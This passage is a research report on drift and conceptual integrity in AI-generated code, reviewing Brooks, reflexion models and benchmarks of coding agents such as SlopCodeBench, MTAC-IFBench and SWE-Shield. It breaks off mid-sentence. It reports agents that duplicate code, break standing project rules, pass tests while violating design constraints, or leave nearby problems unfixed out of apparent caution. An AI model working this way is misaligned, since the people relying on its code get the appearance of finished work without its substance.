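# Keeping Many AI-Generated Outputs Consistent with One Intent

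## What it means for many outputs to follow one intent

People now use AI systems to produce whole codebases, sets of documentation, families of interface screens and libraries of mathematical proofs. In software, coding agents do most of this work. These are language models that read, edit and run code through tools over many steps, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A large project can take hundreds of separate sessions or many agents working at once. The results are supposed to form the one thing the person in charge wanted, and checking each result separately is not enough to tell whether they do.

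A coding agent might write the accounts, calendar, payments and messages modules of a clinic's small booking application in separate sessions. Each module handles failures correctly, but in a different way. The accounts module raises an exception, which stops the program unless the calling code catches it. The calendar module returns an empty value. The payments module returns a record whose status field reads "declined", and the messages module runs a function that the calling code supplied to handle failures. Programmers use all four methods, and a reviewer who reads any one module by itself finds nothing to correct.

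Then a fifth session writes the booking page, which calls all four modules. Its code catches only exceptions, because the agent had read only the accounts module. When a bank declines a patient's card, the decline raises no exception, so the page confirms the appointment. The booking page can be fixed, but each later page will need to handle the same four conventions.

### The terms

An *artifact* is one output that someone can inspect on its own, such as a source file, a document, an interface screen or a formal proof. The *intent* is what the person in charge wants the whole set to be, including the parts nobody has written down. People can't compare an artifact with the intent directly, so they compare it with a *reference*, a written or executable stand-in such as a specification, a test suite, a rule file or a theorem statement.

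*Conformance* means that an artifact agrees with the intent or its reference. *Mutual consistency* means that the artifacts in a set agree with one another, whether or not they match the intent. *Drift* is the loss of either one as a set grows or changes, even though each step may look acceptable alone.

For coding agents, the usual written reference is a *context file*, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent reads at the start of each session. Ghimire and Damian (2026) give a short example in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* The file lists the main folders and what each holds, then states that code in the client folder must never import from the server folder and that only the database folder may import a certain database library. Rules like these are *standing constraints*, meant to hold for every artifact or every turn of a project rather than for one task.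 A context file can be wrong about its own project. In the repositories that Ghimire and Damian checked, the code already broke 18% of the dependency rules when they were written.

### Agreement with each other, agreement with the intent

Suppose all four clinic modules had silently ignored failures and kept running. They would be consistent with one another, but the clinic would have an application that nobody wanted. A reviewer who looks only for modules that differ from the rest would approve it.

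Outputs can also clash when they all follow the same rule, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose the clinic's context file had said that every module must report every failure to its caller. The four modules in the example all obey that rule but still clash, because it doesn't specify how to report a failure. If each module picked one of the four methods at random, the chance of all four matching would be 1 in 64, since each of the last three would have a one-in-four chance of matching the first.

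A difference between two outputs is a fault only if the intent requires them to be alike, and real projects leave some details open on purpose. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product in which Codex wrote every line. The team required agents to check the form of data where it enters a part of the system, but did not prescribe how. The model seemed to default to Zod, a library nobody had specified, which made the code more uniform than the rule required. The team accepted the remaining differences as long as the code was correct, maintainable and legible to later agent runs, even where people would have written it in a different style.

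Sometimes people rank the two kinds of agreement explicitly. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analyzed 91 files of rules that engineers at a global technology company had written for a coding agent, one file per project. In many of the files, the engineers told the agent to follow company-wide style guides. In one rule, though, they told it to give the existing patterns of the code it was editing priority over the general guides. This rule puts mutual consistency with the surrounding code ahead of conformance to the company's reference, which is reasonable if that code is in good order, but if it isn't, an agent following the rule will continue the disorder.

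### The arithmetic of checking a set

Small failure rates add up. If each of 100 artifacts conforms with probability 0.99, and the failures are independent of one another, the probability that all 100 conform is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If each artifact independently has a 99% chance of conforming, the probability that all 1,000 artifacts in a set conform is about 0.00004. For even a set of 100 to have a 99% chance of containing no failures, each artifact could fail only about once in 10,000 times.

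The 0.37 figure assumes that artifacts fail independently, which is probably false for artifacts from a single language model. Without that assumption, the chance that a whole set is correct could be anything from 0 to 0.99. If a single misreading of the intent spoils either all 100 artifacts or none, 99 sets out of 100 are clean and the remaining one is wrong throughout. If every set instead contains exactly one bad artifact, no set is clean. Both cases average one bad artifact per set, so even an accurate pass rate per artifact doesn't determine how often a whole set is correct.

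Checking every pair in a set of n artifacts for mutual consistency takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 artifacts and 499,500 for 1,000. Even checking every pair may not be enough. If module A imports B, B imports C, and C imports A, no pair shows a conflict, but the three together form a circular dependency.

If a reference completely specifies a feature ("report failures by raising an exception"), then artifacts that match the reference on that feature also match one another. Checking 100 artifacts therefore takes 100 comparisons with the reference instead of 4,950 comparisons between pairs. This reduction explains why nearly every remedy for drift involves writing something down, though it applies only to features the reference states.

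### Conceptual integrity, erosion and drift

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Brooks (1975), in *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that "conceptual integrity" is the most important consideration in system design. He thought a system should reflect one set of design ideas, and that it is better to leave out a useful feature than to have many "good but independent and uncoordinated ideas". The clinic's four ways of reporting an error are an example of such uncoordinated ideas.

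Brooks compared software with cathedrals. Most European cathedrals mix styles because later builders wanted to improve on earlier ones, but at Reims eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep the design whole. When software lacks unity, Brooks thought, the usual cause is that managers split the design itself among many people. He had done this on OS/360, an IBM operating system. The head of a ten-person architecture group said it could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The head of 150 implementers offered to have them done on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who finished three months late anyway and produced worse specifications. He estimated that the resulting lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

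From this and similar experience, Brooks concluded that a design "must proceed from one mind, or from a very small number" of minds that agree. A few architects should write the complete description of what the user sees, and many implementers can then build it in whatever way works best. In this report's terms, a small group should own the reference. The evidence is one manager's recollection of a few IBM projects, without a comparison to isolate the cause, and Brooks admitted that many factors went into the OS/360 decision. He was well placed to estimate the year of debugging, but the figure is still a guess.

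Perry and Wolf (1992), in *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, distinguished two ways a system loses its design. *Architectural erosion* comes from violating the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. *Architectural drift* comes from insensitivity to the architecture, and it leads less often to disaster than to a system that resists adaptation and lacks "coherence and clarity of form". They added that drift obscures the architecture, which makes it easier for people to violate. Both happened on a small scale in the clinic application, where four sessions broke no rule but left the handling of failures obscure, and the fifth let a failure vanish.

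Perry and Wolf wanted an architectural description to carry only the constraints that are necessary at the architectural level. By default, whatever the architect leaves unconstrained "may take any form desired by the designer or implementer". This does little harm with one sensible designer, but forty designers who never meet can produce artifacts that are each permitted and still clash. Part of Perry and Wolf's answer was architectural style, a looser set of shared decisions about a system's elements and their arrangement, which can coordinate several architects and make violations easier to notice.

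Later usage has blurred the distinction between drift and erosion. According to *Understanding Architecture Erosion* (2021), people often use "erosion" for any divergence between the intended and the implemented architecture. Drift in the general sense defined earlier covers both of Perry and Wolf's terms. In the coding benchmark SlopCodeBench, *structural erosion* is instead a metric for the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in its most complex functions.

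### Reflexion models

Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, turned the comparison between a design and its code into a calculation. An engineer first draws a high-level model, with boxes for modules and arrows for the calls expected between them. Call this set of arrows H. A tool extracts the actual calls from the source code. The engineer then writes a map that assigns source files to boxes, and the tool carries every call through the map, which yields the set S of arrows present in the code. Three results follow:

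- convergences, H ∩ S: arrows in both the model and the code;
- divergences, S \ H: arrows in the code that the model lacks;
- absences, H \ S: arrows in the model that the code lacks.

The main example is the virtual memory system of NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. A developer who knew other Unix systems but not this one drew a model from experience and wrote a seven-line map. The tool compared the model with more than 15,000 calls extracted from the code. Three of the modules are enough to show every kind of result: VMPolicy, which holds the memory policy code, Pager, which holds the paging code, and FileSystem, which holds the file system code.

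| Call | In the developer's model | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMPolicy to Pager | yes | yes | convergence |
| FileSystem to Pager | no | yes | divergence |
| Pager to FileSystem | yes | no | absence |

The developer looked up the calls behind the divergence and found that they belonged to optimizations, in which the file system code relied on information from the pager. The reference model was only one person's expectation of how such a system is usually built, and here it was incomplete. In other cases the code was at fault. For example, the method found modules in a program-restructuring tool that broke the tool's own layering. A divergence marks a place where the reference model and the code disagree, and an engineer still has to decide which of them should change. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected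 violations four months later, and architects often changed the model instead of the code. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models*, a 1997 paper by the method's inventors, describes it as a way to exploit the drift between documents and code rather than remove it.

The method also checks only the relation that the engineer chose to extract. A diagram of the clinic application's calls would show the booking page calling all four modules as planned, so every arrow would converge even though the patient would still have an appointment and an unpaid bill.

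### Why production by AI makes the problem sharper

Unlike Brooks's implementers, a coding agent starts each session without memory of the project. Much architectural knowledge is unwritten, and human newcomers acquire it over weeks of reading code and talking to colleagues. An agent, as Ghimire and Damian put it, is a newcomer at the start of every session, so someone has to give it any knowledge it needs beyond what it reads in the code. Anthropic's engineers, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, call this lack of memory the core challenge of long-running agents. They add that most complex projects do not fit into a single *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

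Writing everything down for the agent runs into the same limit. The OpenAI team tried one big AGENTS.md, and Lopopolo reports that it failed. The long file crowded out the task and the code, so agents missed key constraints, and its rules went stale because people stopped maintaining them. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to other documents. Even a good file may not be enough, because one study that Ghimire and Damian cite found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on.

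When the written reference doesn't cover a case, the agent follows the existing code instead. Some of the rule files that Dong and colleagues studied rely on the agent to infer correct patterns from code already in the project. Lopopolo reports that Codex replicates whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including uneven or poor ones, and that this leads to drift over time. These failures are correlated, because Codex copies a bad pattern from one file into later ones. Lopopolo's team at first spent every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up by hand.

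Agents also work in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 1,000 agents, each in its own sandbox. It also reports that early attempts at the same project, a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, failed because agents lost track of the project's state. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they work together as long-lived equals without a clear hierarchy. It adds that harmless quirks in single agents might compound into unwanted results overall, which would be the clinic's problem on a larger scale.

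Volume is also a problem. Anthropic (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day, or more than twenty a minute, in September. At OpenAI, three engineers using Codex merged roughly 1,500 changes in five months. Human review was optional, agents did most of the reviewing for each other, and the main constraint was people's capacity to test the product. Willison (2026), in the blog post *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, writes that one programmer can now produce a hundred times more code but cannot stay on top of that much. Willison also thinks that slowness used to protect conceptual integrity, because an odd feature rarely seemed worth a week's work. Now that such a feature takes an hour, it often seems worth adding, so software grows "little weird bumps in funny different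 directions".

Agents also have some advantages over people in staying consistent. Agents that run on one model share many habits, whereas each person on a team of 150 brings their own. Automatic checks can also hold agents to pedantic rules that people would resent, with little extra work for the agents. The OpenAI team eventually replaced its Friday cleanups with mechanical rules that encode its preferences and background agents that look for deviations and propose repairs. Lopopolo writes that a rule, once encoded, applies everywhere at once, and that the approach has worked well through the product's internal launch. This report comes from a developer of the tool and covers a codebase five months old, so it leaves open how the coherence of a fully agent-written system changes over years.

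## SlopCodeBench: agents that keep extending their own code

The OpenAI team cleaned up after its agents, first by hand and then with automatic checks. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) built *SlopCodeBench* to measure what happens without that cleanup. In this benchmark, an agent writes a program and then has to extend it several times. "Slop" is slang for plentiful, poor-quality AI output. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

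### How the benchmark works

At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it starts a fresh session with a new specification and the folder as it left it, but without the earlier conversation or specifications. It therefore has to work out what the program already does from its own code.

The specifications describe only what a user of the program can observe, such as commands, inputs and outputs, so the agent has to choose its own functions, files and classes. It never sees the tests, because they can reveal the expected code structure. Orlanski and colleagues also never swap in a clean reference solution between checkpoints, so the agent has to keep building on its own early decisions.

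One of the problems, code_search, asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. It has five checkpoints:

1. The tool searches Python files for an exact string or a regular expression, and prints one line of JSON for each match.
2. It also handles JavaScript and C++, and each search rule can name the languages it applies to.
3. It matches code by structure. A pattern can contain placeholders such as $X, which stands for any suitable piece of code. If $X appears twice, both places must match the same text.
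4. It gains selector rules, which pick out elements of the parsed code, and automatic fixes, which rewrite the code that a rule matches.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

The first specification mentions only Python, so an agent can satisfy it with Python hard-coded throughout. That agent then has to rewrite code at checkpoints 2 and 5, while an agent that kept all language-specific code behind a single interface has much less to change. In one solution, the function find_matches_in_file() had grown to 117 lines by the last checkpoint, with a separate branch for each kind of rule and nearly all of the program's decision points.

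### The two metrics

Orlanski and colleagues measure this kind of growth with a metric called structural erosion. It starts from *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a CC of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. The metric gives every function f a complexity mass, which also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

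Structural erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = (mass of all functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 24 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a CC of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 24 × √100 = 240. Each small one has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, or 160 for all ten. Erosion is therefore 240/400 = 0.60. If the agent adds a feature by putting six more branches and 21 more lines into the large function, that function's mass rises to 30 × √121 = 330, and erosion rises to 330/490 ≈ 0.67. If the agent instead splits the six branches between two new functions like the small ones, erosion falls to 240/432 ≈ 0.56.

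In the second case, erosion falls even though the large function is as tangled as before. An agent can lower any such ratio by adding simple code elsewhere. The cutoff is also abrupt, since none of a function's mass counts toward erosion at a CC of 10, but one more branch makes all of it count.

The other metric, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that are flagged or cloned) / (all lines)

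A line counts as flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. It counts as cloned if it belongs to a block with the same structure as another block. A line that is both flagged and cloned is counted once.

Neither formula refers to an intended design, because the benchmark doesn't have one. It therefore can't detect erosion in Perry and Wolf's sense, which is the violation of an architecture, and its metrics are only proxies for coherence. They would miss the fault in the clinic application, where four modules reported failures in four ways. If every function there had a CC of 10 or less, erosion would be zero, and the four methods differ too much to count as clones. Cloned blocks are consistent when the agent copies them and become inconsistent only if a later change is made to one copy but not another. The verbosity score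 is the same whether or not the copies are consistent.

### How the agents did

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them in their developers' own coding tools. The baseline prompt asked the agent only to implement the specification and keep track of the software packages it used. No model solved any of the 36 problems from beginning to end. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%).

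This strict score includes all tests from earlier checkpoints, so an early mistake counts against every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it. On the tests for new requirements alone, GPT-5.5 passed 55 checkpoints. On the core tests, which cover only behavior that the specification states or shows, it passed 131. The agents built much of what the specifications described, and more often failed on error handling or edge cases that they had to infer.

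| Model | All tests | New tests only | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
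| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Across all models, structural erosion rose in 77% of runs through a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

The clearest example comes from Claude Opus 4.7 on a problem called forge. At the first checkpoint, its main() function had 38 lines and a CC of 13, and used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a CC of 92, which raised its complexity mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop. For each of seven options, the loop had two nearly identical branches, one for the form "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin", and the agent never wrote a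 shared helper for them.

Copying of this kind accounts for nearly all of the rise in verbosity. Duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the agents' individual lines didn't get noticeably worse as the programs grew.

It is less clear that erosion did any harm within the benchmark. A checkpoint's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next one (−0.02) and only a weak correlation with what the next one cost (0.17). Program size, measured in lines of code, was a better predictor of both (−0.21 and 0.50). Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula, with different cutoffs and weights for size, and the correlation with passing stayed near zero. The problems have at most eight checkpoints, so a tangled structure may not have had time to cause failures.

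### Comparison with human repositories

To compare the agents' code with human-written code, Orlanski and colleagues computed both metrics for 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from the history of each. The latest versions of these repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' code averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Erosion in the repositories varied little with popularity, averaging 0.33 in hobby projects with under 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in projects with over 10,000.

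A high verbosity score isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because throughout the library each family of models has its own implementation, which repeats a lot of code.

The agents' code also got worse faster than the human code. Erosion rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.005 in the human repositories, and verbosity rose by 0.014, compared with 0.002. I would put little weight on the ratios between these rates, since the units differ.

 

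A checkpoint is a whole batch of new requirements for an agent, but in a human repository it is one sampled commit, which may come months of work after the previous one, so the share of projects that got worse is a fairer comparison. Erosion rose in 53% of the human repositories, compared with 77% for the agents. The gap was smaller for verbosity, which rose in 68% of the human repositories, compared with 75.5% for the agents.

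Decline over time explains only about a third of the gap between agent and human code. An average problem has 5.4 checkpoints, so the code has about 4.4 steps in which to get worse. At 0.026 per step, erosion rises by about 0.12 over a whole problem, whereas the average agent score is 0.34 above the human one. Most of the difference must therefore be present in the agent's first version.

### Better instructions

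If most of the gap is there from the start, better initial instructions should close much of it. Orlanski and colleagues tested two alternatives to the baseline prompt on three OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before coding, write the simple solution first and refactor at the end.

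| Model | Erosion: baseline | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | All tests: baseline | All tests: anti-slop | All tests: plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was 0.21, below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity was close to the human level. The paper's abstract reports an initial improvement of up to a third in both metrics. That is about right for verbosity (34.8%) but understates the improvement in erosion, which the body of the paper puts at up to 62.3%.

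Even with these instructions, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average, and strict scores fell by 2.4 points with anti-slop and 3.6 with plan-first. Each combination of model and prompt had only one run, so some of the drop in scores may be due to chance.

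The wording of the anti-slop prompt may have contributed to the decline. From the second checkpoint on, it included the instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages the restructuring that a growing program needs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plan-first prompt included an instruction to refactor every time and the code still got worse. Neither prompt included a design for the particular program, and no separate agent cleaned up the code, so the experiment didn't test whether the OpenAI team's remedies would have slowed the decline.

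### When people wrote the original code

In practice, most agents work on code that people started. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this case. In each of its 100 tasks, two agents start with a real Python repository and try to match the behavior of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent looks at the tests that still fail and writes up to five requirements, and the other implements them.

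The agents' changes accumulate here too, but on a structure that people designed. Orlanski and colleagues object that agents in such benchmarks never face the consequences of their own early design decisions, and that requirements derived from tests can give away part of the answer. However, the design does allow comparison with a human solution. On the problems that the agents solved, 15 of 20 models beat the human code on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse than the human code on a maintainability index that takes complexity into account. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit, local conventions more readily than the qualities of a codebase as a whole.

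Two studies of real projects measured what changed after people adopted coding agents. Both used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in each adopting project with the change in similar projects that did not adopt. If adopters grew by 20% and the others by 8% over the same months, the method attributes the 12-point difference to adoption.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar ones that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. The total complexity of their code rose by 41.6% and warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30.3%, and both increases lasted. The effects on quality were stronger in projects where the people who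 set up Cursor also made most of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor was the cause.

Much of this increase reflects growth, because larger codebases tend to have more warnings and more complexity. When He and colleagues controlled for size and other trends, the effect on warnings disappeared and the extra complexity shrank to about 9%. They found no significant change in the share of duplicated lines, which is surprising given the copying in SlopCodeBench. This may be partly because their tool usually counts only duplicates of at least ten statements in a row.

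*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) counted *architectural smells*, which are patterns of dependency between parts of a system that tend to make the system hard to change. Circular dependencies are by far the most common. The study compared 74 Java projects that had adopted coding agents with 77 that had not, from six months before adoption to six months after.

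The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1%) while the amount of code grew by 12.8%, so smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against reading this as an improvement, because the smells were still there and only the amount of code had grown. SlopCodeBench's erosion score can be misread in the same way. The confidence interval for the change in the number of smells is also wide, from a fall of 8% to a rise of 11%. The study lost some of the largest projects because the analysis tool ran out of memory on them.

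Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside modules while respecting the boundaries between them. They have not tested this, but it would fit all three studies, since SlopCodeBench and He and colleagues measured complexity within the code and only the Java study measured dependencies between packages. The age of the projects is another possible explanation. The Java projects were about six years old on average, so people had set the boundaries long before agents worked on the code, whereas SlopCodeBench agents had to set their own. Larsen and Moghaddam name new projects as one of the most valuable cases to study next. They also note that detecting erosion in the strict sense requires comparing the code with an intended architecture, which is rarely available at scale for open-source projects. The field studies lack this comparison, as does SlopCodeBench.

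### Newer models

*AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) found that more capable models wrote more bloated code, with parts that depended more heavily on one another, and that detailed prompts did not prevent this. The SlopCodeBench scores support the finding about capability for Anthropic's models but contradict it for OpenAI's. Erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. Between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the strict score rose from 9.7% to 14.8%. The large effect of the anti-slop prompt also seems to conflict with the claim that prompting doesn't help, although the two studies used different measures. Bloat seems to depend at least partly on how a developer trains its models, and not only on how capable they are.

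Duplicated code has been a persistent complaint. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) says that GitClear, a company that analyzes code changes, reported a rising share of copied code and a falling share of moved code, a sign of refactoring. The review also describes a study of thousands of GitHub repositories in which many of the problems introduced by AI-written commits remained in the latest version.

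The same habit appears in guidance for a model much newer than any in the SlopCodeBench results. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists it among behaviors users may notice, describing a coding agent that "repeats existing code instead of merging it" or reports nearby problems without fixing them. The heading, "Say who owns the code", suggests that the agent may avoid changing code it doesn't regard as its own. If so, some duplication comes from caution, and an agent with clear permission to restructure a project might duplicate less. The guide doesn't report how often the behavior occurs.

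## MTAC-IFBench and SWE-Shield: project rules that tests do not check

SlopCodeBench doesn't give its agents a design to follow, so it can't measure whether they would keep to one. Several benchmarks from 2026 either give a coding agent explicit rules or collect rules that a project's reviewers have enforced, then check the agent's code against those rules as well as against ordinary tests.

### One hundred projects with accumulating rules

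*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents keep following standing constraints as a project goes on. Its 100 software projects include websites, small applications and data analyses. In each project, the agent gets a context file of general rules, followed by 5 to 10 user requests, or turns (7.04 on average). The first request is for a basic skeleton, and each later one adds or changes a few features.

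The requests contain rules too. Each turn can introduce new rules or replace earlier ones, up to two changes in total, and a rule stays in force until a later request replaces it. The rules in the context file never change. Wen and colleagues sort all the rules into six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | required words, tone and format | Every code file must contain "TODO". |
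| Language | human language and file encoding | All code comments must be in Chinese. |
| Quantity | sizes, counts and complexity | Every code file must have exactly four comment lines. |
| Style | layout, naming and programming approach | Function names must be in lower case, with underscores between words. |
| Environment | where files go and how the agent handles them | The agent must back up a file before changing it. |
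| Workflow | tools, order of work and testing | The agent must run a code checker and fix every error. |

Wen and colleagues report an average of 91.33 constraints per project, or about 13 per turn. This figure must count a rule again at each turn where it applies, because a context file has at most eight rules and each turn adds at most two, which limits a seven-turn project to 22 different rules.

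Scripts check the rules with a clear-cut answer, such as the number of comment lines. For the rest, Wen and colleagues use a judge agent, a model that can run tools. It inspects the project and the record of what the coding agent did. On a sample of 400 verdicts, the scripts and the judge agent each agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time.

### Most rules followed, but rarely all of them

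The benchmark has two scores for following rules. The *constraint success rate* is the share of constraints in force that the agent met. The *all-constraints-met rate* is the share of turns in which it met every one. If an agent meets each of 13 constraints 80% of the time, and its failures are independent of one another, the chance that it meets all 13 is

0.8^13 ≈ 0.055.

An agent can therefore follow most of the rules at every turn and still almost never produce a turn that fully conforms.

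The best of the 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of constraints. It met every constraint in 12.7% of turns, and only one other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, exceeded 10%. The 12.7% figure is higher than 5.5% partly because early turns have fewer constraints.

The all-constraints-met rate is also sensitive to grading errors. If the graders wrongly failed 5% of the constraints that an agent had met, an agent that met every constraint would get a perfect grade in only about half its turns (0.95^13 ≈ 0.51). The graders agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, so an error rate of that size is possible, and the true all-constraints-met rates are probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

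Both scores fell as projects went on. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 | All met, turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.6% | 72.7% | 67.7% | 14.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
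| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Much of the drop in the right half of the table comes from the growing number of constraints. An agent that met each constraint 86% of the time throughout a project would meet all of them in 22% of turns with 10 constraints in force, and in 5% of turns with 20. The constraint success rate is better evidence of drift. It fell by only 6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but by about 23 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5.

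That fall may have causes other than forgetting. Only the longer projects reach turns 9 and 10. A rule about every file also gets harder to satisfy as files accumulate, since one bad file breaks it. Later turns also contain rules that replace earlier ones, and agents followed these less well than newly added rules. Wen and colleagues suspect that the old version, still present in the conversation, interferes with the new one.

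The context file gives a cleaner comparison because its rules stay the same throughout. Compliance with them fell much less over the turns than compliance with rules from the conversation. Easier rules in the file probably don't fully explain this difference. In an experiment on 30 of the projects, Wen and colleagues moved the same rules to the system prompt or to the user's first message, and agents typically followed them less well.

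Agents were nearly perfect on file encodings and locations, but did badly on exact quantities, coordinating multi-step work, and keeping names and programming style consistent across a project. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents lose track of the project as a whole. This may be right, but a naming rule applies to every function, so an agent that remembers the rule can still break it with one slip.

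The agents still built working software. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90.2% of the functions users asked for and met 78.6% of the constraints.

### Design rules from code review

A language model wrote most of the MTAC-IFBench rules from templates. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, instead looked for rules that real projects had enforced. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, checks whether a patch that passes a project's tests also follows the project's design. Each task is a single repair to existing code, so the benchmark measures conformance at one moment and can't show drift.

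Their main example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A contributor fixed a reported problem with duplicate entries in database results by calling distinct(), a function that removes them. The fix passed all the tests, but developers later withdrew it because it failed on PostgreSQL, one of the databases Django supports. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different function. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, it used distinct() and passed every test in SWE-bench, a standard benchmark of real software repairs.

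Reasoning of this kind sits in the comments on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that other developers review before accepting. Yu and colleagues extracted it in four steps:

1. A language model reads the review comments six at a time and picks out design suggestions along with the reasons for them.
2. A program finds the code before and after the review, and a model judges whether the contributor adopted the suggestion.
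3. The pipeline groups similar suggestions and merges them into a constraint, which states a design problem, the acceptable solutions and the conditions under which each solution applies.
4. The pipeline matches constraints to issues, and two human annotators check every match.

The first three steps produced 10,885 constraints. After the human check, the benchmark had 1,787 constraints attached to 495 issues from six projects.

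Three language models compare a patch with each constraint and vote on whether the patch satisfies it, the patch violates it, or the constraint doesn't apply. A patch counts as satisfying the design only if at least one constraint applies and the patch satisfies all that do.

On the easier part of the benchmark, which consists mostly of short fixes to Django and the mathematics library SymPy, agents passed the tests on 70% to 77% of issues, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied the design. On the harder part, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, passing the tests on 43% of issues and satisfying the design on 50%. Its patches broke at least one constraint in 37% of cases, and no constraint applied in the remaining 13%.

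These numbers may not reflect a weakness specific to AI. None of the study's four research questions compares agents with people, and Yu and colleagues found that some patches accepted by human developers also fell short. Reviewers often comment because a person's first version did something they objected to, so people must break many of these constraints in their first drafts too.

### What passing the tests predicts

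If passing tests were a good sign of respect for the design, patches that pass should satisfy the constraints much more often than patches that fail. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the harder issues, the percentages of all patches were:

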